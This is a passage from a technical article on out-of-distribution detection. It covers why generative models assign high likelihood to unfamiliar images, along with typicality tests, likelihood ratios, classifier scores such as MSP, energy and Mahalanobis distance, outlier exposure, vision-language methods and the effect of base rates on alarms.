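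Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the architecture of normalizing flows causes this failure. Flows such as Glow use coupling layers, which transform half of the numbers based on the other half. As Li and colleagues describe the argument, these layers encourage the model to learn how nearby pixels are related instead of what the image shows. This may well worsen the failure in flows, but PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder fail in the same way without coupling layers.

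These explanations are compatible. A model can reach a high likelihood largely by learning local regularities, and images of house numbers follow many of the same regularities in a simpler form.

### Testing for typicality

If unfamiliar images can score too high as well as too low, a natural repair is to flag both. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues does this for a batch of M images. It flags the batch if

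$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \epsilon.$$

Here Ĥ is an estimate of the entropy, computed by averaging −log p(x) over the training images, which worked better than averaging over samples from the model. The threshold ε is the 99th percentile of the left-hand side over many batches of size M, drawn at random from familiar images held out of training, so about 1% of familiar batches should cause a false alarm.

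Averaging scores over a batch makes small differences easier to detect. In the normal example, data with a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 1 score about 31 nats too high. That is less than the spread of 39 nats for a single input, but about four times the spread of 7.8 nats for the average of 25 inputs.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well. A variant that ignored the volume term and used only the distance of z from the origin flagged just 35% of batches of 25, so removing the volume term is not a good solution either.

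The test fails when familiar and unfamiliar data have similar likelihoods. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of likelihoods as new faces, so no batch size would help. The same problem occurred with PixelCNN trained on clothing and tested on images of printed letters, where the test flagged only about 1% of batches at every size tried. A method that compared the images more directly, using information from the model about each one, flagged every batch of ten images.

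A batch test also assumes that all the images in a batch come from the same source. For single images, Serrà and colleagues scored the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.845 for house numbers but only 0.458 for celebrity faces, which is worse than guessing. (Their comparison of methods also lists 0.42 for the typicality test among the AUROCs, but this is the share of pairs flagged.)

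Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property of the data is examined. In the normal example, an image in which all 3,072 numbers equal 1 lies 55.4 units from the origin, which is the typical distance, so it passes the typicality test. But its numbers average 1, while the average of a genuine sample would be within a few hundredths of 0. The origin itself has a typical average but fails the distance test.

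### Comparing with a background model

A different repair compares two densities. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) assume that an image consists of a background, which familiar and unfamiliar images share, and a part with meaning, such as a shirt. They train a second model to capture only the background and score each input by

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

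where θ is the main model and θ₀ the background model. A low score counts as unfamiliar.

Suppose the main model gives a picture of a shirt a log-likelihood of −200 for the background and −1,000 for the shirt, while the background model gives −200 and −1,300. The picture's score is the difference between the two totals, which is 300. Both models might give a picture of a handwritten digit −250 for the background and −400 for the digit. Its total likelihood is much higher than the shirt picture's, but its score is 0, so the ratio correctly marks it as less familiar.

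The background model has the same architecture as the main one but is trained on corrupted images. Each pixel has a fixed probability, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, of being replaced with a different random value. This should destroy the objects in the image but preserve its general statistics. Some versions also penalize large weights to keep the background model simple.

For a PixelCNN++ trained on images of clothing, the AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994. The plain likelihood had mostly reflected the share of black pixels in an image, with a correlation of 0.85. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.095 to 0.930.

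Ren and colleagues also built a more realistic test from 250-letter fragments of bacterial DNA. The training data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar data from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The plain likelihood largely followed the share of the letters G and C. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, which is still far from reliable detection. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.695. Classes that were genetically further from the familiar bacteria were easier to detect.

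The method needs some unfamiliar data to tune the amount of damage. Ren and colleagues used printed letters for the clothing model, greyscale photographs for the CIFAR-10 model, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA model. They report that simulated unfamiliar data can also work.

The background model must also differ from the main one in the right way. In the normal example, adding noise with variance 0.2 to the training data gives a background model with variance 1.2. The ratio then averages 24 for familiar data and 216 for data with half the standard deviation, so it ranks them in the same wrong order as the density does. A background model with a small variance would flag these data, but it would make data with a large variance look familiar.

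### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with an ordinary compression program. If L(x) is the compressed size of an image in bits per dimension, their score is

$$S(x) = -\tfrac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where d is the number of dimensions and a high score counts as unfamiliar. This is also a likelihood ratio, because a program that compresses an image to n bits in effect gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A house number has a high likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model, but it also compresses well, and the subtraction corrects for this.

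The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compression program:

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
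| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The AUROC in the last row should be 0.5, since these images are familiar. It is higher for Glow because the familiar data in the comparison are training images, which the model fits slightly better than new ones. So part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 probably reflects the difference between training images and new images of any kind. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, both collections of everyday photographs, also share some kinds of object with CIFAR-10, so a low AUROC on them is not entirely a failure.

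The correction has no parameters to tune, but the user has to choose a compression program. When Glow was trained on clothing, the AUROC for detecting digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. FLIF usually compressed best, and Serrà and colleagues suggest that better compression gives better detection.

The results of one earlier fix have been hard to reproduce. In 2018 Hyunsun Choi, Eric Jang and Alexander Alemi trained several generative models and scored each input by the mean of the models' log-likelihoods minus their variance. With models trained on images of clothing, they reported an AUROC of 1.000 for house numbers and 0.766 for digits. Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate the method's reported performance, and Ren and colleagues, using five models, measured only 0.221 for digits.

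### Densities depend on the coordinates

All the density scores so far come from imperfect models, so one might hope that a perfect model would make Bishop's rule work. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not. The reason is that a density measures probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on how one writes down the data. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the density becomes

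$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

Suppose the time between patients arriving at a clinic is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. In hours, the density is e⁻ˣ, so a gap of 36 seconds (0.01 hours) has a density of 0.99 and a gap of four hours has a density of 0.018. A rule that rejects the 5% of gaps with the lowest density rejects those longer than three hours. If the clinic records the logarithm of the gap instead, the density becomes xe⁻ˣ, which is 0.0099 for the 36-second gap and 0.073 for the four-hour gap. The rule now rejects gaps shorter than about two and a half minutes or longer than about 4.8 hours. It therefore rejects the 36-second gap and accepts the four-hour gap, the reverse of its earlier decisions, although both versions use the exact density and contain the same information.

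Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Suppose the data have a positive density p(x) on a convex region, and s(x) is any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Then there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at each point equals s(x). It stretches only the last coordinate, by a factor of p(x)/s(x). Where p(x) is twice s(x), for example, the data spread over twice the space and the density halves.

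In other coordinates, the distribution is uniform over a cube. All inputs then have the same density, so neither a threshold nor a typicality test can reject any of them. A second theorem shows that fixing the overall distribution, say as a standard normal, does not solve this problem. Given any two points in two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates swaps their densities and leaves the distribution unchanged.

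Ordinary pixel values can cause the same problem as these transformations. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. To a human, the white pixels are the obvious outliers. However, the blacks occupy a volume of colour space 1,000 times as large as the whites do, so both have about the same density. Rejecting low-density pixels under a perfect model therefore removes only the grey ones.

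The argument assumes that the familiar data have a positive density everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh report that Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath instead assumed in 2021 that familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap, and concluded that badly estimated densities cause the paradox. Under that assumption, a perfect model gives every unfamiliar image a density of zero, and no change of coordinates can alter that. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere.

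A positive density can still be extremely small. Suppose each pixel value has noise with a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from the nearest noiseless photograph by ten levels in every value. Its log-density would be about 150,000 nats below that of a typical photograph, so a threshold on the density of pixel values would easily reject it. Estimation error therefore remains a plausible cause of the result with house numbers, although Le Lan and Dinh's theorems show that removing the error would not guarantee detection in general.

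Likelihood ratios avoid the problem with coordinates. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels:

$$\frac{p_{f(X)}(f(x))}{q_{f(X)}(f(x))} = \frac{p_X(x)}{q_X(x)}.$$

If q is the distribution of gaps when patients arrive in a rush, with a mean of 0.1 hours, the ratio for a 36-second gap is about 0.11 whether the clinic records hours or their logarithms. The user has to specify q, but using a density threshold also amounts to choosing one. As Le Lan and Dinh note, Bishop's rule is equivalent to a ratio in which q is uniform. A distribution that is uniform in hours is not uniform in their logarithms, so switching from one to the other implicitly changes q.

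The theorems do not directly apply to discrete data, because relabelling the possible values leaves their probabilities unchanged. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments assigned probabilities to whole-number pixel values and still gave house numbers higher probability, so the choice of coordinates cannot explain every case. But discrete data require a similar choice about which values to count as different. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common and a model learns the frequency of each breed, an average dog breed has only a hundredth of the probability of an average cat breed. A probability threshold would then reject dogs long before cats, which is useless to someone looking for other species. Merging the breeds into "dog" and "cat" removes the difference, but the right categories depend on what the user wants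 to detect.

### Better models that detect worse

Even in fixed coordinates, a model that fits the familiar data better can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and inputs with low density under the model count as unfamiliar. The AUROC is 0.855 when μ = 0, where the model matches the familiar distribution exactly, and 0.921 when μ = −2, where it fits badly.

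The correct model gives a familiar value of −2 the same low density as an unfamiliar value of 2. The badly fitting model gives almost all its low densities to large values, and the unfamiliar data tend to be large. It therefore ranks the data in nearly the same order as the true likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score for telling the two apart. Li and colleagues accordingly give the best μ as minus infinity, though μ = −2 already achieves nearly all the gain. But the gain depends on where the unfamiliar data lie. If their mean were −2 instead of 2, the correct model would still score 0.855, but the model with μ = −2 would score 0.145.

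Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in image models. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class, to the internal features that a classifier trained on ImageNet computes for each image. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the fit to familiar data got steadily worse, but detection of images from new classes got steadily better. In another experiment, they trained normalizing flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The flows with the worst fit detected badly, but beyond a certain point a better fit also reduced the AUROC. These experiments show that a model with a good likelihood does not reliably detect unfamiliar data well, although the best compromise could differ for other unfamiliar data.

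Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a more modern image generator that learns to remove noise from images. Its training loss approximates a bound on the likelihood, so a high loss can indicate an unfamiliar image. With a model trained on ImageNet, the loss detected photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures. When they added noise to the textures, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them. Removing noise from a photograph of an animal requires continuing edges and repeated patterns, and this ability is probably enough to reconstruct many textures.

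## Flagging inputs by a classifier's scores and features

Generative detectors score an image by how well a model accounts for its pixels. A more popular approach reuses an ordinary classifier and checks its outputs or internal numbers for anything unusual. This takes little extra computation because the hospital already runs the classifier. The internal numbers also usually reflect the content of an image better than raw pixels do, but the classifier learned them only to tell a fixed list of classes apart.

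### How softmax hides an unfamiliar input

Suppose a network distinguishes pneumonia, heart failure and a collapsed lung. For a clear case of pneumonia, its last layer returns 10, 4 and 3, one number per class. These numbers are the logits f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

With logits of 10, 4 and 3, pneumonia gets a probability of 0.997, since e¹⁰ is about 403 times e⁴ and 1,097 times e³. For a knee X-ray, the logits might be 6, 0 and −1. Each is 4 lower, but the differences between them are the same, so pneumonia again gets 0.997.

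The three probabilities always add up to one, which leaves no probability for any other condition or for a knee. The list of classes therefore acts as a fixed prior that gives zero weight to anything not listed, and the image can only change how probability is divided among the listed classes.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) scored each input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the most likely class. A detector flags the input if its MSP falls below a threshold. This baseline relies on the empirical finding that correctly classified inputs tend to have a higher MSP than misclassified or unfamiliar ones.

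The ranking can be useful even when the probabilities are far too high. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 0.91, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because most real digits scored even higher. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 0.95. The score worked much less well on text that resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles gave words from blogs an average MSP of 0.93, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

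### Keeping the level of the logits

The knee X-ray shows what the MSP discards, namely the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}.$$

The temperature T is usually 1. Familiar inputs should have a low energy, so the detector flags an input if −E(x) falls below a threshold. With T = 1, the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit plus E(x), so the two scores differ only by the largest logit. They can still disagree completely:

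| Image | Logits | MSP | −E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pneumonia | 10, 4, 3 | 0.997 | 10.0 |
| Knee | 6, 0, −1 | 0.997 | 6.0 |
| Halfway between pneumonia and heart failure | 9, 9, 1 | 0.50 | 9.7 |

The energy separates the knee from the two chest X-rays, while the MSP flags only the ambiguous chest.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images and so aligns the energy with the density of the data, but the usual training loss does not force this alignment. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 4 to every logit of an image would lower its energy by 4 without changing the loss. How closely the energy follows the density depends on the network and how it was trained.

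In their experiments with a CIFAR-10 network, replacing the MSP with the energy reduced the average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number datasets. The gain was therefore mostly at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

### Distances between features

The logits are a short summary of a much longer list of numbers h(x), the features in the layer before. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to measure how far these features lie from those of the training classes. The detector computes the mean feature vector μ_c of every class c and one covariance matrix Σ for the variation within classes. It then scores an input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class:

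$$s(x) = \min_c\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

An input with a large distance counts as unfamiliar. The covariance matrix adjusts the distance for how much features vary among familiar inputs. For example, being 3 units from the class mean adds 1 to the score for a feature with a within-class standard deviation of 3, but 36 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the features of every class are normally distributed with the same covariance, the score is, up to constants, the negative log-density under the nearest class, so it is a form of Bishop's density rule applied to features instead of pixels.

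Hybrid methods combine features with logits. Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), which Haoqi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the fact that familiar features mostly vary along a limited number of directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe how it works: ViM measures the residual r(x), the part of the features outside these main directions, and adds its length to the logits as if it were one more class. The score is the softmax probability of this extra class:

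$$s(x) = \frac{e^{v(x)}}{e^{v(x)}+\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad v(x) = \alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert.$$

The constant α scales v so that its average on training images equals the average of their largest logits. If that average is 10 and the clear pneumonia image has a residual of average length, its score is about 0.50. If the knee image's residual is 20% longer, its v is 12 and its score is 0.998. The residual can add information because the last layer may largely ignore the directions the residual lies in, but the extra class is built only from familiar images.

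### Features that were never learned

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which listed class is right, and distances measure whether an input has unusual features.

Their simplest example is a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Training did not reward learning features that separate cats from dogs, because the network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without them.

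To measure this problem in larger models, Li and colleagues extracted features from four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used familiar images and three OOD datasets, one of which, ImageNet-OOD, consists of photographs from other classes. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar features using labels for both, and tested it on new images. Normal detectors don't have these labels. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 to indistinguishable features, and argue that no feature-based detector can close it. But the gap shows only the limits of linear separation, and a more flexible oracle might do better.

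The rest of the error comes largely from irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features with variance 1, and an unfamiliar image is shifted by 5 standard deviations in only one of them. The shift adds 25 to the squared distance on average, but the squared distance of familiar images has a standard deviation of about 45, so the AUROC is only about 0.65. A detector that used only ten features, including the shifted one, would reach about 0.99.

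Li and colleagues tested this by restricting the Mahalanobis score to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, computed from familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept whichever number worked best for each OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the selection removed almost all the error that the oracle could avoid. But the directions did not transfer between datasets. For one transformer, those chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. A user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect therefore cannot choose directions this way.

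Scores based on logits have further problems. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes and so have several correct labels. The networks gave these familiar images low confidence, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. The networks also often gave unfamiliar images high confidence. On striped textures, all the logit scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, the MSP, the largest logit, the energy and the entropy each had an average FPR@95 above 60%, so most unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar.

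The same happened with text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on sentences from image captions. Every logit score classified at least 95% of them as familiar. This is less of a concern because the captions pose the same task with the same possible answers, and BART may have answered many of them correctly.

These errors decrease slowly as models get larger. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. With this model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 0.05 below 1. The best of six ordinary detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, and choosing the directions with knowledge of the OOD data removed much of that difference. Two hybrids, ViM and a simple sum of the Mahalanobis and MSP scores,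 helped on textures but were not consistently better elsewhere.

### Training on outliers

If the right features depend on the unfamiliar data, an obvious remedy is to show the network some. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x')\Big].$$

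The first term rewards correct labels for familiar images x. The second is smallest when each of the K classes gets probability 1/K for an outlier x′, and α sets its weight. Liu and colleagues instead trained their CIFAR-10 network to give familiar images a low energy and outliers a high one. Training with outliers from a large collection of small web images cut the average FPR@95 from 33% to 3%, while outlier exposure gave 9%. They report that accuracy on familiar images stayed similar.

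Li and colleagues found a larger drawback when they trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure from the start, using a different set of outliers. Detection improved on most OOD datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. But accuracy on familiar images fell. Under covariate shift, such as blurred images or photographs of the same classes from other collections, the network lost over 10 points of accuracy compared with ordinary training. This is a serious problem for a hospital, which would want a pneumonia classifier to keep working when a new scanner makes the images look slightly different.

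Another option is to add an "other" class. This gives the model a hypothesis for inputs outside the known classes, but the network has to learn from examples what belongs there. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The "other" class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had already objected that there can be infinitely many kinds of outlier, and that covering them might take an exceedingly large network.

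Benchmarks can easily miss this weakness, because they often test a detector on new images from the same OOD dataset that helped to fit it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared this practice with a stricter test, in which they fitted a detector on several OOD datasets and tested it on one it had never seen. The table gives average AUROCs for a linear detector fitted to the features, alongside a score that needs no OOD data:

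| Familiar data | Fitted, same OOD dataset | Fitted, unseen OOD dataset | No OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on unseen OOD datasets than the score that used no outliers.

Lee and Kang's explanation for this is that if the outliers all resemble a few particular classes, a detector can learn to recognise that pattern without learning anything about novelty in general. They tested this explanation with two detectors that had the same number of parameters. One took as input 13 summary numbers that don't reveal which class an image is near, and the other took 13 random combinations of features that can. The loss on unseen datasets was several times larger for the second detector. Tuning a single constant on a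 separate OOD dataset, as many papers do, caused no such loss.

Their result also raises the possibility that Li and colleagues' oracle, which was trained and tested on images from the same OOD dataset, succeeded partly by recognising that dataset. If so, the features contain less general information about novelty than the oracle's AUROC suggests.

### Distant and similar classes

In their defense, these methods have produced much better results with larger pre-trained networks. Li and colleagues themselves found that detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy across 54 models, and they recommend that anyone using a classifier for detection pre-train it on many classes.

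Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested one strong network, EVA02-L, with 21 detectors. The table gives its lowest FPR@95 on several OOD datasets, with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data:

| Unfamiliar images | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked by hand for familiar classes | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
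| Textures | 21.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These are excellent results for distant classes, and even the 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD is far below the averages that Li and colleagues reported. However, the comparison makes the detectors look better than they are, because the best of 21 was chosen separately for each dataset after seeing the results. The ImageNet-OOD result is also harder to interpret because the dataset's images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which EVA02-L had trained before its final training on the 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues saw a sudden jump in AUROC for other networks with the same overlap. Wide pre-training helps because it leaves fewer classes that are new to the network, but testing on classes it has already seen doesn't measure how it handles new ones.

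Rozumnyi and colleagues built the last dataset in the table from labelling mistakes in ImageNet-1k. An earlier team of annotators had been unable to assign 2,597 test images to any of the 1,000 classes. Using reverse image search and a language model, Rozumnyi and colleagues identified 655 of these that clearly showed something outside those classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish labelled as an electric ray. Because these images came from the same source as the familiar ones, a detector cannot recognise them by a difference in photographic style. Of eight networks, the best accepted 64.4% of them as familiar and the worst 80.2%. The dataset is deliberately hard because it contains only images that ImageNet's annotators mislabelled, so it shows how detectors perform on near misses rather than on unfamiliar images in general.

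Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer a different defence, arguing that researchers have often paired detectors with the wrong networks. The Mahalanobis score, for example, was unreliable on ImageNet until later work scaled all feature vectors to the same length. They take this as evidence that the principle behind the score was sound but the features had an unsuitable shape.

They then tried to predict, without any OOD data, which detector would work best for a given network. Their predictor used eight measurements of the network's features and last layer, such as how tightly each class clusters and how evenly the classes spread out. After training on one architecture, it produced a shortlist of detectors for each network of another architecture. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best possible choice was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector.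 But this measure counts only the best detector on the shortlist, which a user without OOD data would still have to identify. The main tests also used small images, so the results may not hold for the largest networks.

### Naming what lies outside

Vision-language models can use a new list of classes without retraining. CLIP, the best known, has one network that turns an image into a vector of length one and another that does the same for text. Training places the vectors of images close to those of their captions. To classify an image, the model compares its vector with that of each class name, and the similarities, divided by a temperature τ, serve as logits. The MCM score is the MSP computed from these logits, so it still assumes a fixed list of classes.

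A method called NegLabel adds thousands of names that are not on the list. If a(x, c) is the exponential of the similarity between image x and name c, divided by τ, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{listed}} a(x,c)}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{listed}} a(x,c)+\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{negative}} a(x,m)}.$$

An input with a low score counts as unfamiliar. Suppose τ is 0.01, the usual value, and a knee X-ray has a similarity of 0.25 to "pneumonia" and 0.30 to the negative name "knee". Ignoring all other names, its score is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007. If the closest negative name were instead "bicycle", with a similarity of 0.15, the score would be 0.99995 and the X-ray would pass as familiar. The method therefore depends on having a suitable name in the vocabulary.

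Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that names are also imperfect substitutes for images, because CLIP places text and images in somewhat different regions. Their method starts with NegLabel and adjusts the vectors for listed and unlisted classes as unlabelled test images arrive. It treats images with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 as familiar and those with a score of at most 0.05 as unfamiliar, and learns nothing from the rest. The results below are FPR@95 with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data:

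| Method | Similar classes | Distant classes |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel | 69.5% | 23.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 52.9% | 13.2% |

The last method has an advantage over the others because it learns from the unfamiliar images during the test. But it could also reinforce its own mistakes if NegLabel confidently accepted a new class.

Purely visual features perform almost as well as NegLabel on distant data. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR@95 of 28.3% for DINOv2 on four standard OOD datasets, using the distance from an image's features to those of its nearest training images. On datasets from the same four collections, Hu and colleagues report 25.4% for NegLabel and 12.8% for their own method.

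Language models can suggest better negative names. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked one for 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 names. On their difficult dataset, the average FPR@95 over eight vision-language models was 58.6% with these names, compared with 74.6% for names from a general dictionary. The best model reached about 51%. When they supplied the true names of the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 13.8% and the best model reached 6.0%. So these models could usually tell unfamiliar objects from familiar ones when the list included the right names, but in practice the user has to guess which names to include.

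Involving a language model more directly has brought smaller gains so far. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multi-round conversation with a model that processes both images and text. With ImageNet-1k classes as the familiar ones, this lowered the FPR@95 on distant data by less than one point compared with an earlier method that used a language model only to suggest names. Large vision-language models also have trouble with unfamiliar data in their own tasks. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that the models' performance dropped notably on unusual examples of even common categories.

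Detection in text also has easy and hard cases. A language model produces a feature vector for every token, roughly a word or part of one, and many detectors average these vectors. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a learned weighting that keeps information about individual tokens. Without any outliers for training, this reduced the FPR@95 from 27.8% to 4.7% on a summarisation task, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% on English-to-French translation.

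### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

In the earlier example of 100,000 X-rays, most alarms were false even though the detector caught 60% of the unfamiliar images. Suppose one input in 1,000 is again out-of-distribution, but the detector catches only 40% of unfamiliar inputs while still raising an alarm for 5% of familiar ones. This corresponds to an FPR@95 of 60%, slightly better than the averages that Li and colleagues found for logit scores. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

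$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.40}{0.001 \times 0.40 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.008.$$

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is therefore genuine. Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar input at the same false alarm rate, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be genuine, because nearly all the alarms come from the 5% of familiar inputs that are wrongly flagged. For half the alarms to be genuine while the detector catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.04%. The usual benchmark figures do not show whether a detector can do this. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other, and also reported a measure that takes the proportions into account.

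Such an alarm can still be useful if checking it takes little effort. About one in 126 flagged X-rays would be unfamiliar, compared with one in 1,000 checked at random. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common unfamiliar X-rays are. If a new disease made one X-ray in ten unfamiliar and the detector still caught 40% of them at the same threshold, about 47% of its alarms would be genuine.

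## What any detector must assume about unseen data

The probability that a single input is out-of-distribution follows from the same kind of calculation as the share of genuine alarms. Suppose a fraction α of all inputs comes from an outside source with density p_out, and the rest from the training distribution with density p_in. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

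The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they give information about p_in but not about α or p_out. Whoever builds the detector has to assume those two.

The answer can depend heavily on that assumption. Take the healthy body temperatures from earlier, with mean 37°C and standard deviation 0.4°C, and a new reading of 38°C:

| Assumed source of unfamiliar readings | α | P(OOD) |
|---|---|---|
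| Fever patients, mean 38.5, standard deviation 0.4 | 10% | 54% |
| The same fever patients | 1% | 10% |
| A broken thermometer, uniform from 30 to 45 | 10% | 14% |
| Patients brought in from the cold, mean 35, standard deviation 0.4 | 10% | practically 0 |

The density of healthy temperatures is exactly right in every row, so more data from healthy people would not settle the matter.

### The alternative behind a score

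A detector that only ranks inputs doesn't need α. The probability above rises with the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) whatever α is, so α affects only where to put the threshold. The Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933 leads to the same ratio without prior probabilities. It states that, among all tests with a given false alarm rate, the one that flags the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most outsiders.

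The test that catches the most outliers does so for one particular p_out. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the best test for the fever patients flags every reading above 37.66°C and catches 98% of them. Bishop's rule, which flags low-density readings on both sides, catches 96%. But the fever test catches none of the patients who came in from the cold, while Bishop's rule catches nearly all of them.

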